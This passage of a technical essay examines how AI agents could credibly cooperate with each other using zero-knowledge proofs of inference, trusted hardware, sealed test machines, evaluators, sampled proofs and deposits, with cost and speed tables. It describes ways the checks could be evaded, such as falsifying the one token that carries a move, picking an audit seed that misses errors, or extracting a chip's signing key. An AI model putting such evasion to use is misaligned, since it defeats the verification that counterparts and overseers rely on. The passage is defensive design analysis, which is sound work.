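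The proof system must also be able to check its own proofs using proofs that are not too much longer. Critch and colleagues assumed that the length of the checking proof is proportional to that of the original. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker limit for one specific system, where the length grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16, and showed that this is enough. The proof took 96,000 of the 159,000 lines of Lean code in their project.

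The search length k has to be large enough. The theorem shows that a sufficient length exists but doesn't calculate it.

Finally, each rule has to defect by default. Critch and colleagues consider a seemingly friendlier program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its counterpart will defect. They show that two copies of it defect against each other when k is large, because the same theorem makes the prediction of defection self-fulfilling.

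Two agents can cooperate under different rules. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its counterpart's. This program and the bounded FairBot cooperate with each other. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* presents nine programs of this kind, with proofs in Lean of how they play against one another.

Trying every possible proof in alphabetical order would take far too long, but the theorem holds whatever order the programs try them in. Critch and colleagues point out that if both programs try the known proof of their cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. An owner could therefore send this proof along with its rule, and its counterpart would only have to check the proof.

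The approach becomes harder if the rule also consults the network, for example by cooperating only if it finds a proof and the network approves the deal. The counterpart then has to prove what the network will do. A property proof can supply a fact about this, such as that the committed network answers "approve" to a fixed text, and the proof system can treat that fact as an axiom. But if the fact is false, the system might prove that a defector will cooperate. No such fact is available for a network that reads free text.

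Critch and colleagues describe a probabilistic version of the rule, in which each program cooperates with probability p if it can prove that its counterpart cooperates with probability at least p. When two copies with p = 0.95 meet, both cooperate at least 90 percent of the time. Each program must still prove that lower bound, and a pass rate from random tests is only statistical evidence.

Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could cooperate in a similar way. Two companies would inspect each other's policies and culture, then sign a document predicting that both will cooperate. The document would work without enforcement because each company already had a policy of cooperating once it knew that the other would. For companies whose agents have secret weights, such inspections could cover everything around the model without examining the model itself.

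### Could a public program do the same job?

One objection applies to proofs about weights in any protocol. Such a proof needs a formal statement, which nobody can write unless a computer can check whether a move is cooperative. But if a computer can check that, a public program can enforce cooperation directly and the proofs add little.

A one-token move illustrates the first half of this objection. Suppose two companies each choose whether to share a file. Each can deposit its file with a public program, which releases both files if both arrive before a deadline and otherwise returns them. Each company gets a payoff of 3 if both deposit, and a company that doesn't deposit gets 1. The proven policy protocol already needs a program like this to stop the second sender from keeping both files. Once the program exists, the proofs only guarantee what it enforces.

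One reply is that a public program controls only what the players have handed over, so it can't stop a company from passing the file on later. But a proof about one model doesn't restrict the company's other systems either.

A better reply is that an owner may need to keep its conditions secret. A bank might share fraud data only with companies that meet certain criteria, which criminals could exploit if they knew them. A zero-knowledge proof would keep the criteria secret, unlike a public program. But the bank could write its criteria as a short program, commit to it and prove in zero knowledge that it followed the program, which takes far less computation than a proof about a language model. The objection therefore mostly succeeds for one-token moves.

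A long service contract is a harder test, because some of its terms are easy to formalize and others are not. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to book a three-night trip and get a visa. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the right consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10.

The agent works inside a sealed program called the Airlock, which also holds the passport and the agency's fee of 300 euros. With every action, the agent must submit a formal proof that the action respects the contract, whatever happens in response. The Airlock blocks any action whose proof is wrong. When the agent proves that the bookings and visa are complete, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family. If the visa application fails or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

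This works even if the agency designed its agent to cheat. In the example, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. It can't prove that the hotel's rating is high enough, so the booking doesn't go through. The family has to trust the Airlock and its description of what each tool does, but doesn't need to know anything about the agent's weights.

Formal contracts can't capture every requirement. A contract might require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so the agent could satisfy every clause with a useless trip. Whether a hotel suits the family is a matter of judgment, so Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an expert, such as a fixed model with a fixed prompt, and treat its rating as final. But a hotel could write its description to get a high rating from the model. The parties can test the expert on misleading examples and prevent the agent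 from asking repeatedly to get a better rating, though these measures don't guarantee that the ratings are right.

A proof of inference is useful here if the expert's weights are secret, because it shows that the agreed model gave the rating. If the weights are public, the family can rerun the model instead. The agent's own weights still don't matter in either case.

Proofs about the agent can help with whatever the contract leaves open. Suppose the formal terms limit how much a cheater can take, so that the payoff from defecting on a cooperator is 3.5 instead of 5. The highest tolerable q then rises from 0.5 to 0.8. A proven pass rate on similar tasks might not justify trust by itself, but it might be enough when combined with such a contract, which would provide most of the protection.

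The objection is weakest for a known model with a public record. Suppose thousands of people have used a model as a negotiator and found that it keeps to the spirit of its agreements. That property has no formal definition, but a counterpart only needs proof that it is negotiating with this model, and "this output came from the weights behind this commitment" is a precise statement. The proof lets the counterpart apply the users' experience to the agent in the current game.

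A public program can't replace the proof here, because no program can check whether a negotiator is acting in good faith. The counterpart could rerun the model if the weights and the whole input were public, but the negotiator's owner may want to hide the prompt, and the developer may want to hide the weights.

The record has to belong to the same combination of model and prompt, since a hidden prompt can change how the model behaves. If each new prompt starts a new record, owners who often change their prompts will never build one. One compromise is to split the prompt into a long fixed part, which has a record, and a short form with a few permitted entries, such as the price limit and the delivery date. The owner would prove that it changed only the entries on the form.

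The users who built the record were probably not trying to make the model misbehave, but an owner that expects to profit might search for wording that does. If the model's weights are public, the counterpart can also search for arguments that make the model concede too much. Keeping the weights secret prevents the counterpart from searching in private, but the owner can still run the model as often as it likes. The record is therefore most informative when the owner has little control over what the model reads and a single game isn't worth much more than the games in the record.

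## What the proofs cost, and cheaper routes to the same assurance

The seventh premise is that making and checking the proofs costs less than the agents gain by cooperating. Under the standard payoffs, each side gains 2 points by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. A short proof about a model with 400 billion weights now costs between half a cent and about four cents, so the premise holds for most deals in which a point is worth at least a few cents. It fails for long conversations and very fast exchanges. Some owners can get similar assurance for less by relying on a chip maker, an evaluator or a deposit.

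### How fast the current systems are

FlashProve and Sable both handle large models. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for small models that proves every token of a reply. The table compares these systems with Song's FlashProve-Next and with zkLLM, the state of the art in 2024.

| System | Weights in the model | Tokens proved | GPU | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Multiple of the model's running time | Hides the weights |
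|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400 billion, 16 billion per token | 24 requests of 1,024 | H100 | 221–226 s | 19 MB per request | 17–21 s | 70–95 | Yes |
| Sable, shorter text | 32 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 141 MB | 19 s | 50 | No |
| Sable, longer text | 32 billion | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 362 MB | 40 s | 41 | No |
| DeepProve | 0.1 billion (GPT-2) | 174 | – | 60 s | – | 1–3.7 s | – | Yes |
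| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | One reply | RTX 6000D | 450 s | 8 MB | 0.01 s | – | Not yet proved |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | – | – | – | Yes |

To compare models of different sizes, *Sable* divides the proving time by the number of weights and the number of tokens. zkLLM took 30.2 trillionths of a second per weight per token. FlashProve takes 0.56, counting only the weights that each token uses, and Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on its 32-billion-weight model. Proving has become about fifty times faster in two years, although newer GPUs account for part of the gain.

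The two large systems are closer in overhead than the table suggests. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times in ordinary use and 94 times at the heaviest load tested, compared with a standard server running the model in 8-bit form. Sable's figures of 41 and 50 are relative to its own integer engine, which is slower than a standard 8-bit server. Against a fast 8-bit server, Sable's overhead is about 90 times.

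A mixture-of-experts model isn't always much faster to prove than a dense one, because the prover still has to handle attention and the commitment to every weight. Sable took 84.7 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a model that uses only 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion weights per token, compared with 92.5 seconds for a model that uses all 32 billion.

DeepProve would need about six minutes to prove 1,024 tokens of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Gailly and colleagues raised the top speed to 1,855 tokens per minute by splitting the work among several machines. FlashProve proves about 6,700 tokens per minute on one GPU, but by default it checks only one token of each request.

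Sable's proofs are inconveniently large for an agent that sends one with every move. Its developer plans to shrink them by adding a second, smaller proof that the verifier accepted the original. The counterpart would then check only the second proof. Proving the verifier's hashing would add about 6 percent to the proving time for 4,096 tokens, but the rest of this second layer hasn't been built yet.

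### What each protocol costs

The prices below are based on $2.50 per GPU-hour, the public rate that *Sable* gives for the RTX PRO 6000, on the assumption that an H100 costs the same. In a full batch of 24, proving a 1,024-token request takes 9.2 GPU-seconds and costs 0.64 cents. An owner who can't wait for a full batch can prove one request alone, but Razzaq reports that FlashProve then proves only 17.41 tokens per second, so the same request takes 58.8 seconds and costs 4.1 cents.

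This gives the following GPU costs per side for one game in each protocol described earlier. Proven simulation averages three rounds when the chance of stopping after each round is one third.

| Protocol | Proofs of inference per side | Cost in full batches | Cost when proved one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching weights | 1, plus the match itself | 0.6 cents | 4.1 cents |
| Known record | 1 | 0.6 cents | 4.1 cents |
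| Proven policy | 2 | 1.3 cents | 8.2 cents |
| Proven simulation | 3 | 1.9 cents | 12.3 cents |
| Disclosed rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a point is worth $1, each side gains $2 from cooperation, so even 12.3 cents in proof costs is only 6 percent of the gain. A proven policy pays off only if a point is worth more than 4.1 cents when the owner makes the proofs one at a time, or 0.64 cents when the owner makes them in full batches. Two agents that trade single web pages for a fraction of a cent would do better with another method.

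In the matching weights protocol, each owner also proves that a random combination of all its weights agrees with its commitment. Nobody seems to have timed this step. Committing to Llama 4 Maverick takes 2,324 seconds and costs $1.61. If the matching step took as long, its cost would use up most of a $2 gain. The two owners could do it once and reuse the result, since their commitments never change.

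Tests cost more, but owners can also spread that cost over many games. Proving a model's answers to 300 test scenarios takes 46 GPU-minutes in full batches and costs $1.92. At zkLLMPoT's speed for a 13-billion-weight model, the same test would take 11 hours and cost about $27. Showing that a model defects less than 0.1 percent of the time takes 2,995 scenarios without a defection, which requires 7.7 GPU-hours and costs $19, or 0.2 cents per game over 10,000 games.

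The counterpart's share of the work is small. It downloads 6.5 MB once for each commitment and 19 MB for each proof, and checking the proof takes 21 seconds on one processor core. A marketplace with a 24-core machine could check about 4,000 proofs an hour.

### Waiting times and long texts

For many agents, the delay is a bigger obstacle than the price. FlashProve takes nearly four minutes to finish a batch of 24 proofs, and they all finish together. A batch of 64 would take almost nine minutes and save only about 10 percent of the GPU time per proof, and Razzaq says such batches are unreliable on a GPU with 80 GB of memory.

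In the proven policy protocol, both sides can make their proofs at the same time, and an owner with two GPUs can prove both answers in parallel. The exchange then takes about 80 seconds, including the checks. An agent negotiating a supply contract can wait that long, but one that trades shares or bids for advertising space can't. Proven simulation is slower because each round depends on the last. With a 10 percent chance of stopping after each round, a game lasts ten rounds on average, which takes about 13 minutes and costs each side about 41 cents.

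Regular partners can avoid some of the delay by exchanging nonces the day before a game and proving their answers to the two fixed texts overnight. This doesn't help if the model has to read something that arrives during the game, such as an offer.

Long texts are harder because attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length quadruples that work. Sable takes 253 seconds to prove four separate texts of 4,096 tokens, but 397.5 seconds to prove one text of 16,384. The long text requires four times as many comparisons as the four short ones combined, so the extra 144 seconds are three quarters of its attention time. For the long text, attention therefore takes about 193 seconds and everything else about 205.

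At 131,072 tokens, about the length of a long novel, attention would take 64 times as long and the rest eight times as long, for a total of nearly four hours and a cost of about $10. Sable can't handle an input that long on its 96 GB GPU, which ran out of memory at 32,768 tokens.

An agent that reasons for thousands of tokens before answering runs into the same limits. FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens. Sable could prove 16,384 tokens of reasoning for 28 cents, but the counterpart would see that reasoning, and the proofs would gradually reveal the weights. The owner of a large secret model therefore cannot yet prove a move based on long private reasoning.

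### Whom the counterpart has to trust

Other methods avoid most of these costs, but the counterpart has to trust somebody or something besides the mathematics.

| Method | What it shows | What the counterpart has to trust | Who handles the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | A stated fact about the committed weights | Cryptography and the verifier's code | The owner |
| Trusted hardware | Which program and model ran on a chip | The chip maker, and whoever can physically reach the chip | The owner |
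| Sealed machine | The result of an agreed test on both models | The same, plus the test program | The machine |
| Neutral evaluator | That somebody tested the model and approved it | The evaluator's honesty and skill | The evaluator, unless every answer comes with a proof |
| Sampled proof | That most of the computation was right | Cryptography, and that any cheating is widespread | The owner, though some methods reveal parts |
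| Rerunning or fingerprints | That a reply came from known weights | Whoever reruns the model | Whoever reruns the model |
| Deposit | That cheating loses more than it gains | Whoever holds the deposit | The owner |

The main advantage of a proof is that it doesn't require a third party that both sides accept. Rivals in countries that distrust each other may find it harder to agree on an evaluator or a cloud provider than two companies in the same country would.

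### Trusted hardware

Some processors and GPUs can sign a report, called an attestation, of which program they are running. The chip hashes the program as it loads, then signs the hash with a key the manufacturer installed. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this as a way to prove that nobody has tampered with the code on an AI chip. If the program also hashes the weights it loads, the other agent learns which model is acting.

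Attestation covers the cases that are hardest for proofs. The model runs in ordinary floating-point form at close to normal speed, and it can read long documents and reason privately for as long as it needs.

The counterpart has to trust the hardware instead, including, according to Song, the chip vendor's signing keys, its firmware and its resistance to side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing or power use. The method works only on particular GPUs, and Song notes that it doesn't extend to Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that NVIDIA's own paper on the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service from what the chip protects against.

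Those exclusions are a serious weakness in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A customer renting a machine in a data center worries about the data center, but here the possible cheater may own the machine and have months alone with it. An owner who extracted the signing key could forge any attestation. The agents could instead run on machines at a cloud provider that neither side controls, but then the counterpart has to trust the provider too. Denial of service matters less, because an agent can treat silence as defection.

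### A sealed machine for both models

Trusted hardware could also bring back the simulation methods from the original program games. Two owners would use a machine that neither of them can look into:

1. The owners agree on a public test program.
2. The machine loads the program, and each owner checks the attestation.
3. Each owner sends its weights, encrypted so that only the machine can read them.
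4. The program runs the models against each other, for example as two ε-grounded FairBots or through 300 scenarios each.
5. The machine outputs one bit, which is 1 if both models pass, and erases the weights.

The computation is cheap because it requires no proofs. FlashProve's overhead implies that running 300 scenarios of 1,024 tokens takes about 38 GPU-seconds for a model like Llama 4 Maverick, or under 3 cents, compared with 46 minutes for the proofs. Sending 400 GB of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over five minutes. The test could also cover long conversations, and each model could read everything the other wrote.

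A single bit reveals little, but an owner could learn more by running the program repeatedly with slightly different models of its own and seeing when the result changed. The program would have to limit how often the same two owners can use it. Both owners also have to read the program carefully, because a badly designed test could let one model print the other's weights in its answer.

The main objection to the sealed machine is that the owner loses the weights for good if somebody breaks in, and few single deals are worth that risk. A forged proof that passes makes the counterpart lose only one game. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a related scheme in June 2025, in which a security chip measures each stage of a computer's startup and a server releases the keys only if the measurements match. noze notes that Anthropic called it an early sketch. Nobody appears to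 have built a sealed machine that tests two secret models against each other.

The idea is most practical when both owners store their models with the same cloud provider, because the provider already has the weights. It also suits cheaper models, such as small ones companies have adapted for a single task.

Fully homomorphic encryption could replace the sealed hardware, as could secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result together without showing one another their inputs. Researchers have applied both to language models. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes using such methods to verify inference, but notes that both add significant overhead, much of it from communication for multi-party computation.

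### A neutral evaluator

An evaluator can judge things that have no formal definition, such as whether a negotiator acts in good faith. It tests the model, then signs a statement that the model behind a specific weight commitment passed. A counterpart that accepts the evaluator's judgment then needs only a proof of inference showing that the approved model made the move. The proof costs 4.1 cents, or 0.64 cents in a full batch.

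An evaluator who has the weights can run 300 scenarios in 38 GPU-seconds and inspect the network's internals. An owner who won't share the weights can answer the evaluator's questions and attach a proof to each answer, which costs $1.92 for 300 answers. The evaluator then learns only the answers, but it can still grade contracts or conversations by hand, which a proof system can't do.

The counterpart has to trust that the evaluator is honest, competent and able to keep secrets. Owners usually choose and pay their own evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. As with pass-rate tests, a registry should list every evaluation when it begins, so that an owner can't try several evaluators and show only the favorable report.

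Without an evaluator or a proof, the evidence is usually the provider's own records. noze points out that the record a company can show an auditor today is a log of requests, and that Amazon Bedrock leaves this logging off by default. Song similarly objects that a signed receipt comes from the party that might be cheating. A signed receipt can still help in court, because it stops the signer from denying what the receipt says.

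### Proofs that check only a sample

A prover can save work by proving only a random part of the computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) reduced proving times from minutes to milliseconds this way, although the proofs are somewhat larger.

The prover commits to the activations, the numbers that the neurons computed. The verifier picks a random output neuron and asks for its value and the values of all the neurons that feed into it. If two neurons with values 2 and 3 feed into it through weights 1 and 4, its value before any further function is applied should be 1·2 + 4·3 = 14, and any other number reveals a mistake. The verifier then picks one of those two neurons at random, checks it the same way, and continues back to the input.

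Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking neurons picked at random from the whole network. In their experiments, two models' computations differed mostly in the late layers, so such a check would often miss a false answer. A path that starts at the output always passes through those layers.

In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, the method always detected when the prover had used a model that behaved very differently. It also resisted several attempts to forge activations, including one that swapped the scores of two answers. These results are experimental, and the formal guarantee covers only models whose behavior differs substantially. The test might not distinguish two models that differ only in one rare situation, such as a large deal with a particular company.

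The method also doesn't hide the model, because the verifier sees activations and every weight leading into the neurons it checks. Anchuri and colleagues suggest ways to add zero knowledge and recommend the current version for audits, repeated queries and provers who face a penalty if caught.

Song's FlashProve-Next samples too, but is designed to hide the weights. Its threshold determines how much of the computation can be wrong without a guarantee of detection. If half of the computation is wrong, each random sample has a one in two chance of missing the errors, and 105 samples all miss them with probability 2^−105. Even a cheater who can retry 2^64 times in private then succeeds with a probability of only about 2^−41, or one in two trillion. The system takes 105 samples from each of three groups of operations, or 315 in all. A stricter threshold needs more:

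| Share of wrong computation that can pass | Samples | Proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 50% | 315 | 1 |
| Just under 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| Just under 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
| Just under 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

The default catches a substituted model. It also catches a provider that saves money by storing numbers less precisely in every matrix multiplication, because each multiplication then counts as wrong under Song's rules.

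Song doesn't guarantee that the system catches an owner who changes only the token that contains the move. Even if the verifier always checked that token, the owner could falsify a number just before it, and no threshold in the table would reliably catch a single false step. A sampled proof is therefore good evidence of which model a counterpart is using, but weak evidence that the model produced a particular move.

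### Rerunning the model

Anyone who has the weights, the whole input and the random seed can check a reply by running the model again. This takes far less computing time than a proof. It even takes less than writing the reply did, because a GPU can process all the tokens of a finished text in one pass.

*VeriLLM* (2025) describes a network in which servers commit to their intermediate numbers and other participants rerun a few randomly chosen positions, which takes about 1 percent as much compute as inference. One honest participant is enough to catch cheating. A participant that finds a mismatch can challenge the server, and a zero-knowledge proof settles the dispute if necessary.

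The server can also send a short fingerprint of its computation. *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.) uses 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, so a 1,024-token reply needs about 8 KB, over 2,000 times smaller than a FlashProve proof. The fingerprints tolerate rounding differences between GPUs, and in the paper's tests, checking them produced no errors and was faster than the original inference.

*Maverick* (2026), a protocol unrelated to Meta's model of that name, lets a client check the server's matrix multiplications as the reply arrives. For Llama 4, the client stores 3.3 GB of data instead of 400 GB of weights, and the server does nothing beyond ordinary inference. The stored data includes one of the model's weight tables, so the protocol suits public models much better than secret ones.

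These methods solve the problem for two agents that run public models with public prompts. If a model is secret, someone other than its owner has to hold a copy. In refereed delegation, two servers run the same model, and the client can find the right answer as long as one of them is honest. If the servers disagree, the client repeatedly halves the range of steps to find the first one where their records differ, then checks only that step. For a million steps, the search takes about 20 questions. Anchuri and colleagues built such a protocol for neural networks. An agent's owner could use it by giving the weights to a second company, but few owners will do that, and the counterpart would have to believe that the two companies weren't working together.

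### Deposits

Owners can also skip most of the proofs by each leaving a deposit with a public program or a third party. The agents make their moves without proofs. Afterwards, a random draw that neither side controls selects some of the moves, and each owner has to prove that its committed model made its agent's selected moves. An owner that can't do this loses its deposit.

As with the fine for unproved moves described earlier, the deposit multiplied by the share of moves audited has to be at least the 2 points gained by defecting on a cooperator. If the draw selects 1 percent of moves, the deposit has to be at least 2/0.01 = 200 points. Fewer audits need larger deposits:

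| Share of moves audited | Deposit needed | Average proof cost per move |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 points | 4.1 cents |
| 10% | 20 points | 0.41 cents |
| 1% | 200 points | 0.041 cents |
| 0.1% | 2,000 points | 0.0041 cents |

The agents no longer have to wait for proofs before they move, but the deposit is tied up until the audit. At 5 percent interest a year, tying up 200 points costs an owner about 0.03 points a day. Honest owners also occasionally lose a deposit because a proof fails. If 1 percent of honest proofs fail, the average loss is 0.01 × 0.01 × 200 = 0.02 points per game.

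Each open game needs its own deposit. Suppose an owner plays 1,000 games at once, with a single deposit of 200 points covering all of them, and defects every time. It almost certainly loses the deposit, but it gains 2,000 points. Separate deposits would total 200,000 points, which a small company might not have.

Random audits work better against a provider that cheats repeatedly than against a player who defects once. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) audit a small fraction of a provider's requests to detect cheaper models, reduced precision and inflated token counts. If a provider cheats on every request and an auditor checks 1 percent of them, the auditor has a 95 percent chance of catching it within about 300 requests. At that rate, a player who defects in a single game escapes the audit 99 percent of the time, so only a large enough deposit can deter it.

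In many games, the victim can see the defection. A company that sent its file and got nothing back can demand a proof. Every defection then leads to an audit, and a deposit of slightly more than 2 points is enough. A small complaint fee, refunded if the accused company fails the audit, would discourage companies from demanding proofs just to waste a rival's GPU time.

If the only question is whether a file arrived, a public program can check that and pay out the deposit without any proof about weights. A proof is useful when the defection might have been allowed, since under a conditional policy a model should defect if its counterpart's proofs failed. A proof of inference shows whether the committed model chose to defect in response to the text it received.

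A deposit can also partly make up for the weakness of sampled proofs. Suppose an owner falsifies one step in 1,000, and the verifier checks 51 steps, the number Song's system checks per group when its random seed comes from outside. The verifier has about a 5 percent chance of finding the false step, so a deposit of a little over 40 points deters the owner. This works only if the counterpart supplies the seed after the owner has committed to its record of the computation. An owner who could choose the seed would pick one of the 95 percent that miss the false step.
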